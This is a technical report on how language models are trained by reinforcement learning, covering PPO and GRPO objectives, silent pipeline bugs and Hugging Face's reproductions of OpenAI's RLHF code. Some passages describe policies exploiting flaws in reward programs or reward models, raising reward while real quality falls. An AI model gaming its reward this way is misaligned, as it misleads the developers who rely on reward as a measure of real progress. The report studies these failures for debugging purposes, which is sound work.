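# Implementation details of reinforcement learning for language models, and whether AI agents can handle them

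## How language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far, and generates text by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then, usually, on a smaller set of example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning normally comes after both. The model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely.

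The model being trained is called the *policy*, a response it generates for training is a *rollout*, and the response's score is the *reward*. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks the result, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running unit tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward programs, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on rewards from checking programs. A rollout can also be a whole episode in which the model searches, edits files or runs code over many turns. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines answering a prompt as a single-step decision problem, and tool use as a problem with many steps in which the model sees only part of the state of its environment.

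The mathematics of reinforcement learning for language models fits on a page or two, but the software is much longer. Whether a training run succeeds often depends on details that papers leave out, such as how the code rescales ("whitens") the rewards, or whether the machine generating the answers has the current weights. Building and repairing this software takes skill, and people now hand that work to AI agents, which are language models that write, run and debug code through tools over many steps. This report examines whether they can do it.

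### One training step

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, splits a training step into six stages and adds a seventh that is easy to forget. The prompts could be, for example, a batch of maths problems with known answers.

First, the *sampler*, which is fast inference software such as vLLM or SGLang, generates several rollouts for each problem and records the probability of every token it draws. This is the slow stage because the sampler must produce tokens one at a time, whereas every later stage can process a finished answer in a single pass. *WAR* (2026) notes that rollouts often take up most of the training time, and that machines with short answers sit idle until the longest ones finish. Tool use adds more opportunities for error, because the sampler has to stop at each tool call, run it, append the result and continue, and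 the code must then exclude the tool's output from the loss, since the policy did not generate it.

Next, a reward function scores each finished rollout, and the code turns the scores into *advantages*. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout or token did than expected. The update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

Once the rollouts are finished, a separate program, the *trainer*, updates the policy. The trainer (FSDP and Megatron are common choices) holds the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's state. It runs a forward pass over the rollouts to compute each token's probability under the current weights, combines those probabilities with the advantages in a loss, and takes a gradient step. Many runs also evaluate a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting model, and penalize the policy for diverging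 from it.

The seventh stage, *weight sync*, copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler, which still has the old ones. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), pipelines sync after one or more optimization steps, either within a shared set of GPUs or between separate ones. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production system with separate GPU pools. Each transfer in that system copies weights directly between GPUs and clears the sampler's cache of earlier computations, so that no cache mixes tokens processed under different weights. If the copy fails or arrives late, the sampler keeps producing fluent text from an outdated policy, and as Verma points out, the loss does not reveal the problem.

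Few teams write all of this from scratch. An overview in *LoongSage* (2026) lists the main open frameworks, including verl, OpenRLHF, TRL, slime (which pairs Megatron with SGLang) and AReaL, which runs generation and training at the same time by default. Sources differ on how common such asynchronous training is. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale implementations as still synchronous, with each batch complete before training starts. Wolfe writes in *Agentic RL*, a practical overview, that most agents are trained asynchronously on separate machines. Both may be right, because Wolfe is discussing only agents, whose episodes vary far more in length.

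### The clipped objective of PPO

Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the standard remedy, PPO. It maximizes

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

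$\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the weights that generated the batch. $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $t$, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The fraction $\rho_t$ is the *importance ratio*. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, which PPO usually computes by subtracting the prediction of a learned value function (a "critic") from the rollout's actual reward. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over tokens in the batch. Code usually minimizes $-L$, so omitting the minus sign trains the model to do worse.

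Suppose the policy drew a token with probability 0.50 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The ratio's band is then 0.8 to 1.2, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.40 to 0.60 for this token. Suppose also that the advantage is +1, and that one gradient step raises the probability to 0.56 and a second raises it to 0.65.

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this token |
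|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | pushes up |
| +1 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | pushes up |
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | zero |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.30 | −1.30 | −1.20 | −1.30 | pushes down |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.80 | zero |

In the third row, the minimum is 1.20, which does not depend on the weights, so its derivative is zero and the token contributes nothing to the gradient. The fourth row shows why the formula takes a minimum. If the same token had a negative advantage, its probability would have moved in the wrong direction, and the objective would keep the full gradient that corrects it.

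The probability rose above 0.60 despite the clip because the second step began inside the band, where the gradient was not zero, and overshot. Nothing then pulls the probability back, and because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can push it further. Clipping does remove the incentive to push it further, which makes a large difference. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues reported an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, though one task accounted for much of the drop in the second figure.

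At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio should be exactly 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, so in many runs clipping should have no effect much of the time. If the ratios differ from 1 at that first step, the "old" probabilities came from a different source, perhaps outdated weights or a sampler that computes slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

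### The basic GRPO objective

PPO's critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}$$

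$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group. For the $i$-th answer, $n_i$ is the length in tokens, $r_i$ is the reward and $S_i$ is the score that enters the group's average. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's importance ratio for token $t$ of answer $i$, and $\epsilon$ is PPO's clipping range. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and over the groups of answers that the old policy produces for them. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is its weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, $\beta=0.04$ and a single update per batch. The divisions by length and by standard deviation bias the training. The KL term can be estimated in more than one way and put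 in more than one place.

Four attempts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of a correct answer gets +1, including tokens that contributed nothing. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Advantages within a group sum to zero, and at the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so the loss at that step, leaving aside the KL term, is exactly zero however much or little the model is about to learn. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run of a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths because it showed zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its steps. On those steps every attempt in the group had failed, but the model was learning steadily on the other steps.

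GRPO is still the most common choice, but it has not replaced PPO. Wolfe cites GLM-5.2, whose developers went back to PPO with a critic. Splitting long agent episodes into pieces gave each prompt a different number of trainable pieces, and comparing them as a group no longer worked well.

### Why faults stay silent

Some failures in these pipelines are obvious. Wolfe quotes one team whose training launched 512 isolated software environments at once and crashed the program that managed them. Such a crash stops the run and usually leaves an error message to work from. A failed unit test helps even more, because whoever wrote it knew the right output. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts crashes with silent bugs, which produce no immediate symptom, and observes that no universal test can catch them because the correct outcome depends on context. This is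 a serious problem in reinforcement learning because, although one can test the advantage formula on four made-up rewards, nobody can specify what the reward of a correct run should be at step 300.

A *silent fault* is an error that lets a run finish and produce plausible curves while changing what the model learns. walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide* lists ordinary mistakes that still let training complete normally: a reversed reward sign, padding tokens (meaningless filler that evens out lengths) counted in the loss, and a wrong marker for where an episode ends.

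Reinforcement learning is difficult partly because the policy generates its own training data. In supervised learning the dataset is fixed, and a bad batch usually affects only one step. In reinforcement learning, a slightly worse policy generates worse rollouts, and the next update trains on them. By the time a problem shows up in a training curve, its cause may be many steps earlier, and several metrics will have gone wrong together.

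The rewards are also noisy to begin with. Rule-based checkers for maths almost never accept a wrong answer, but Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which the checkers recognised only 86% to 93% of right ones. Training can still work when many rewards are wrong. In one experiment the survey covers, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A bug that mis-scores 40% of questions might therefore lower the score by less than four points, which a researcher could mistake for the effect of a poor learning rate.

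That tolerance is not universal. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the flips reached 30%, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on entirely wrong labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points and did no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while an error the policy can learn to trigger may ruin it. This seems right, and it makes debugging by eye harder, because an exploitable error raises the reward. With one set of leaky unit tests, training reward rose by more than 8 points while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

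A wrong gradient can also improve the real score, because a small step raises the expected reward whenever it has a positive component along the true gradient. A badly distorted update can therefore still raise the reward, though more slowly or towards a different solution. The extreme case is a purely random reward, which raised one Qwen model's score by 21.4 points in an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families did not respond this way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced the gain to benchmark problems that had leaked into the model's earlier training data, combined with a side effect of clipping. If a token already has probability 0.90, its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops upward pushes but does stop downward pushes below 0.72. Random rewards therefore favour whatever the model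 already found likely, including memorised answers in this case. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement.

Researchers can check a suspected fault by training with and without it and comparing the results, but results also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same objective and different seeds measured one effect as +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, a wider spread than the difference between the two objectives being compared. Verma puts the spread between seeds at about 0.05 and calculates that confirming a 2-point gain would take about 99 seeds. Results vary much less in other set-ups. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measured standard deviations of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter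 model. Some of the spread comes from the test itself. With five seeds, *SD-Search* (2026) found deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets of more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on one with 125. A couple of runs on a large test set will reveal a large fault, but may well miss one that lowers a small model's score by two points.

### Three abilities

Whether AI agents can handle this work depends on three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others. The first is writing a pipeline that runs, with the sampler, trainer and reward function connected and the job finishing. The second is getting the pipeline to learn, so that a held-out score goes up. The third is finding out why a pipeline does not learn, by tracing the symptom to a stage of the loop and proving the link with a measurement.

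An agent's success at one reinforcement learning task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. A training loop still runs if it never copies the updated weights to the sampler. A model's score can rise even when the rewards are random, as happened with Qwen, or because the agent borrowed a known recipe and tried learning rates until one worked. An agent may also fix a broken run by restarting it with new settings, without learning what was wrong, and then meet the same fault in the next project.

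There is some direct evidence that noticing a fault and explaining it are different skills. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 779 training runs, 768 of them injected with one of 16 types of fault. One type, "update freeze", leaves training running while effective updates nearly vanish. They also built an automatic system that reads the training measurements. It scored 88% at detecting obvious faults and 74% at detecting subtle ones on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. For naming the type of fault, the figures were 86% for obvious faults and 42% for subtle ones. The system's attempts at repair helped in 46% of cases.

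These figures are for a purpose-built monitor on a small arithmetic task, not a general coding agent. They probably overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers kept only the runs in which the injected fault left the trace they expected.

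## Reproducing OpenAI's 2019 training code

OpenAI's first public code for training language models on human preferences is a good first case because researchers later rebuilt it from scratch and could compare every number with a working original. The code uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* trained on people's comparisons of answers supplies the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the paper's "stylistic" tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more, and labelers chose the happiest or most vividly descriptive of four continuations, depending on the task. People preferred the model trained with about 5,000 such choices to the original model 86% of the time.

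The OpenAI team also introduced a silent bug when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem in the morning, after it had finished.

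In October 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra published Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes their reimplementation of this code in PyTorch, the framework that most open projects now use. A later version, ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also names the framework JAX. The team set the unusually strict goal of matching OpenAI's learning curves, not just reaching a higher reward, and got nearly identical curves on the two stylistic tasks.

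### Getting the original to run

To get curves to match, the three researchers first had to run OpenAI's four-year-old code from the public repository *lm-human-preferences*. Its instructions call for TensorFlow 1.13.1 and CUDA 10.0 (Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs), and mention tests on eight V100 GPUs. The code lacks gradient accumulation, the usual way to process a large batch in small pieces, so it runs out of memory on one V100 and also on eight V100s with 16 gigabytes each. It does not run on the newer A100s either. Hugging Face attributed this to an incompatibility with "Cuda 8+", which cannot be quite right because the code needs CUDA 10. More likely, the old TensorFlow predates the CUDA versions that support A100s. The researchers therefore needed eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour.

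Part of OpenAI's data had also been lost or corrupted, so the researchers substituted similar public datasets. They could not tell whether this changed the results. The two programs can still be compared with each other, since both can use the same substitute data, but any comparison with the figures in the 2019 paper is weaker. The public code also differs from the paper's set-up in that it supports only the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and only the simpler procedure in which people label the starting model's answers once, before training.

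### The scale of the reward

A reward model learns from comparisons, so its training loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. The spread of the scores can also vary from one training run to the next.

OpenAI's code fixes both with two numbers, a gain $g$ and a bias $b$. The reference model writes answers to a sample of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the code computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. To reach a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 it then sets

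$$g=\frac{1}{\sigma},\qquad b=-g\mu,\qquad r_{\text{normalized}}=g\,r+b$$

Suppose the scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Then $g=0.5$ and $b=-1.5$, so a raw score of 3 becomes 0 and a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The code sets $g$ and $b$ this way once before training the reward model and again afterwards, both times using answers from the frozen reference model. After that, $g$ and $b$ stay fixed, so a rising reward means that the reward model scores the policy's answers higher than the starting model's.

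The normalization matters because other constants in the program depend on it. OpenAI's code gives a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. On the normalized scale, this is a moderate penalty, one standard deviation below the average answer. On the raw scale of the example, it would be two standard deviations below. Another reward model might rank every answer identically but have a mean of −3, which would put a raw −1 one standard deviation above average. The policy would then learn to leave out the full stop, and the reward curve would rise as it did so. The KL penalty also depends on the scale. In the stylistic tasks, its coefficient starts at 0.15 and the target divergence is 6, which gives a penalty of 0.9, or nearly one standard deviation of normalized reward. If the raw standard deviation were 2 and the code skipped the gain, the same penalty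 would be half as large relative to the spread of rewards.

Some later work standardizes the rewards within each training batch instead. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) justifies this by pointing out that subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of answers but can change the variance of the gradients. The drawback is that the batch average is then zero at every step, so a researcher who is debugging has to log the raw scores separately to see any progress.

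### Whitening

A second rescaling happens later, inside the PPO update. OpenAI's `whiten` function rescales a set of values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with an option to add the original mean back. The code uses this option for the per-token rewards but not for the advantages.

Hugging Face tested the function on nine values from 1.2 to 2.0 and found that a literal translation into PyTorch gives different results. To compute the variance, TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, $n$, while PyTorch by default divides it by $n-1$.

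| Original value | TensorFlow | PyTorch, default setting | PyTorch, dividing by $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0.051 |
| 1.6 | 1.600 | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| 2.0 | 3.149 | 3.061 | 3.149 |

With nine values, the default setting shrinks the spread by about 6%. The discrepancy is only about 0.002% for OpenAI's stylistic tasks, whose batches held 1,024 continuations of 24 tokens. It would matter for an algorithm that takes a standard deviation over only four answers, where it is 13%.

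A worse mistake is also easy to make with this function. It multiplies by `rsqrt(var)`, and a reader commented under the post that it should divide. Multiplying is correct because `rsqrt` is the reciprocal of the square root. Dividing by `rsqrt(var)` would in effect multiply by the standard deviation. The code wouldn't crash, but with the nine values above, the deviations from the mean would come out about 15 times too small.

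### Temperature and dropout

Samplers usually have a *temperature* setting, $T$. The model produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible token, the sampler divides the logits by $T$, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. OpenAI used 0.7 for the stylistic tasks and treated the sharpened distribution as the policy, so its code also divides the logits by 0.7 when it computes log-probabilities for training. When the three researchers left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

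If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 1, and 0.95 and 0.05 at temperature 0.7. If the sampler draws at 0.7 and records its own probabilities, but the trainer doesn't divide the logits by the temperature, the importance ratio for the rarer token is 2.2 before any learning, far outside PPO's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. That error is easy to spot because the ratios at the first gradient step should all be 1. But if the trainer computes both the old and the new probabilities without the division, the ratios are exactly 1 and the check passes, even though the trainer is optimizing a different distribution from the one that was sampled.

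Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, distorts the ratios more visibly because two passes over the same text with the same weights give different probabilities. OpenAI turned it off for policy training, and the PyTorch version does the same.

Some randomness is still necessary, because processes that share a seed could draw the same random numbers and add less variety than their number suggests. OpenAI's code runs eight processes, one per GPU, and gives each its own seed by adding 100,003 times the process number to a base seed. However, it shuffles the dataset with the same seed in every process, which the researchers believe is a bug.

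### Padding and the end of a response

The model should behave as if the padding in a batch were absent. Hiding the padding from the model's attention isn't enough, because GPT-2 also receives each token's position as an input. OpenAI's code therefore renumbers the positions. For a prompt with one real token and two padding tokens, followed by three response tokens, it assigns positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the response begins at position 1, directly after the real token. Counting the padding would start the response at position 3, and every probability after that would be slightly wrong.

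To reproduce OpenAI's logits with Hugging Face's transformers library, the researchers had to put the padding on the left and pass in the corrected positions by hand. Their logits then matched OpenAI's to the four decimal places they printed. During generation, however, the library corrects the positions itself, and generation collapsed when the researchers passed them in there too.

OpenAI's 2019 code and the transformers library also differ in when they stop generating text. Models mark the end of a text with an end-of-sequence token. In the stylistic tasks, OpenAI's code ignores this token and always samples the full 24 tokens, then cuts the continuation at the first full stop from token 16 onwards and has the reward model score what remains. The transformers library stops at the end-of-sequence token by default. Passing it a configuration that turned this off had no effect because the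 model's stored configuration overrode it, so the researchers had to edit the stored configuration directly.

### Where Adam adds epsilon

With all of this in place, one discrepancy remained, and it lay in a component that few people would think to suspect. Adam is the standard optimizer for neural networks, and both frameworks provide it under the same name. It keeps two running averages for every weight, $m_t$ of the gradient and $v_t$ of the squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other, so that weights with small gradients still move. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave this update:

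$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts the steps. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how much weight the averages keep on past values. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and dividing by $1-\beta^t$ corrects this. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

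PyTorch implements this formula. Substituting the definitions of $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ gives

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

Kingma and Ba also described a slightly faster order of computation, and TensorFlow uses that one:

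$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\hat\epsilon}$$

The two lines differ only in the last term. They agree if $\hat\epsilon=\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, but in both frameworks the user sets a single constant. TensorFlow's documentation says that its epsilon is the paper's "epsilon hat", but users who don't know to look for this are likely to miss it. If a user enters $10^{-5}$ in both, TensorFlow adds $10^{-5}$ at every step, while PyTorch effectively adds $3.2\times10^{-7}$ at step 1, $1.0\times10^{-6}$ at step 10, $3.1\times10^{-6}$ at step 100 and $8.0\times10^{-6}$ at step 1,000. A full run with OpenAI's settings for the stylistic tasks has about 7,800 steps.

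A smaller term in the denominator means a larger update. On the first step, the formulas reduce to $\alpha g/(|g|+\epsilon)$ for PyTorch and $\alpha g/(|g|+31.6\,\hat\epsilon)$ for TensorFlow, where $g$ is the weight's gradient. With both constants at $10^{-5}$, a weight with a gradient of $10^{-3}$ moves by 0.99 of the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.76 in TensorFlow. A weight with a gradient of $10^{-5}$ moves by 0.50 and 0.03 respectively, a sixteenfold difference. TensorFlow's version therefore has the unplanned effect of slowing the weights with the smallest gradients, most strongly at the start of training.

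To measure the effect, the researchers recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code, fed them to their own trainer, and compared the policies after two epochs. They did this once with PyTorch's Adam and once with their own version, which used TensorFlow's formula.

| After two epochs on the recorded data | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
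|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the change in log-probability | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about 6 times as far in KL divergence, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as often. One token became 81% more likely, compared with at most 23% in the original. The last column makes the diagnosis convincing because changing only the placement of one constant brought every figure back close to OpenAI's.

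It is less clear how much harm this does. With the smallest GPT-2, the two optimizers performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam produced much bigger early spikes in both score and KL divergence. In one sentiment run, KL divergence reached 17.5 against a target of 6. The researchers interpreted this as over-optimization, meaning that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors. That is plausible, but they had no human ratings of the text to confirm it.

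*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) offers one possible reason why size matters. In its experiment on ordinary language modelling, raising epsilon to $10^{-4}$ worsened the loss by 0.10 in a model of width 256 and by 0.30 in one of width 1,024. Epsilon matters when it is comparable to the typical gradient of a single weight, so if those gradients are smaller in bigger models, the same epsilon has a bigger effect there.

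Outside reinforcement learning, *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports similar results for every epsilon from $10^{-6}$ down to $10^{-15}$. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lowering epsilon from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ allowed larger steps early in pretraining, and the model learned faster and more stably. These findings need not conflict with the GPT-2 XL result. A model has no abilities to damage at the start of pretraining, but a large step at the start of reinforcement learning can make a competent policy worse and move its output away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward is unreliable.

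### What the reproduction did not recover

The reproduction stopped at summarization, which the 2019 paper had tested on news articles and Reddit posts. One run took almost four days with the GPUs about 30% busy, which comes to roughly $3,000 at Amazon's price. Training was also brittle. The reward went up, but the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour the original is known for. Ziegler and colleagues' policies had become "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Their main model copied 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The summaries from the new runs looked overfitted instead.

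This failure could have had several causes, so it is not evidence of a particular bug. The original models that learned to copy had 774 million parameters, and people kept labeling their answers throughout training, which Ziegler and colleagues considered important for summarization. The public code uses a smaller model and a simpler procedure without continued labeling, and the data may also differ, so even a perfect translation might not have produced the same behaviour. At $3,000 a run, testing each explanation separately was too expensive.

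### The 2024 summarization reproduction

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) returned to summarization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, this time to reproduce OpenAI's better-documented 2020 work on Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate for every stage, and described 25 implementation details. Larger models did better, as in OpenAI's results. With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

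The most widely relevant detail is the choice of padding token. Many models come without one, and a common shortcut is to reuse the end-of-sequence token. Because training code excludes padding from the loss, this shortcut also excludes the real end-of-sequence token at the end of every example, so the model never learns to stop during SFT. Huang and colleagues report that such models often keep writing one summary after another. The code raises no error, and the SFT loss looks normal because the missing token is only one among dozens.

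This problem also affects the reward. The reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training makes only the number at the end-of-sequence token meaningful. In one printed example, the final number is 0.65, while those at earlier tokens go as low as −7.04. A summary that never ends therefore has no valid score. The program also finds the end-of-sequence token by taking the token just before the first padding token. If padding and end-of-sequence are the same token, the program reads the score one position too early, which in the printed example gives 0.24 instead of 0.65.

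Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not finish, a rule they suspect OpenAI used too. An early draft of the RLHF Book lists a similar rule, under which the reward model scores only responses that reach the end-of-sequence token. As with the missing full stop in 2019, whether −1 is a penalty depends on the scale of the other scores. The team shifted the reward model scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, but did not rescale the spread. In two of the examples they print, the SFT model's finished summaries score −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either. It probably helped that these SFT models had already learned to stop.

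They also tested reward whitening, which OpenAI's 2019 code always applies. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 judged them worse, though there was little difference at equal length. The whitening formula may explain why. In a 30-token summary with a score of 3 at the end and 0 everywhere else, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so whitening turns each zero into −0.09, even with the mean added back. If those statistics are typical of the batch, ten extra tokens lower the total reward by about 0.9. The 2019 code sampled a fixed number of tokens for each task, so the policy could not avoid this penalty by writing less, but it can when response length varies.

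Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed without any apparent bug. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. They earned more total reward than the healthy runs, so they would have looked best on the reward curve alone, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies were writing sentences without spaces between the words.

### What still applies

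Pipelines have changed since 2019, and some of these details no longer matter. A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no arbitrary zero point, so it does not need a gain and a bias. However, any fixed penalty for bad formatting or excessive length still has to suit the scale of the other rewards. Teams that use a reward model still follow the old layout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a score at the end of the response and a KL penalty spread over the tokens.

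Temperature, dropout, padding positions and end-of-sequence handling matter in every pipeline, because each one changes either the token probabilities or which tokens count toward the loss. They may cause more trouble now than in 2019, since a separate program now generates the rollouts and has its own defaults for stopping and temperature.

The Adam discrepancy rarely comes up now, because few people move a training recipe from TensorFlow to PyTorch. It also nearly vanishes at PyTorch's default epsilon of $10^{-8}$. For the weight with a gradient of $10^{-5}$, the first step would be 0.999 of the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.97 in TensorFlow. Epsilon is still worth checking, because *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that some popular training codebases set it to $10^{-5}$.

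### Symptom, measurement and check

The Adam fault made the policy move too fast in the first updates, causing spikes in KL divergence and score but no error message. A high learning rate, a missing temperature division or a badly scaled reward could produce much the same symptoms. Random variation between seeds would make these causes even harder to tell apart on a learning curve.

The revealing measurements, taken after a couple of epochs on a single batch, were the largest and smallest importance ratios, the share of ratios clipped, and the variance of the change in log-probability. They take minutes to collect, and a sixfold difference in them is unlikely to be noise.

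Training on fixed prompts, responses and rewards recorded from a working OpenAI run ruled out the sampler, the reward model and the dataset as sources of the difference, so the fault had to be in the trainer. Swapping only the optimizer then showed that it was the cause.

Most new pipelines have no trusted original whose numbers can be recorded for comparison. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different $\varepsilon$* (2026) offers a partial substitute. Adam's running averages do not depend on epsilon, so a few extra lines of code can calculate, during training, what the same gradients would have done with a different constant. This isolates the direct effect of epsilon without a second run, but it cannot show how the policy, having moved differently, would have generated different data. Someone must also already suspect epsilon to use it. Huang, Liu and von Werra could see that their numbers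 did not match the correct ones, but an engineer or AI agent building something new has to decide without that comparison whether a largest ratio of 1.81 is a fault.

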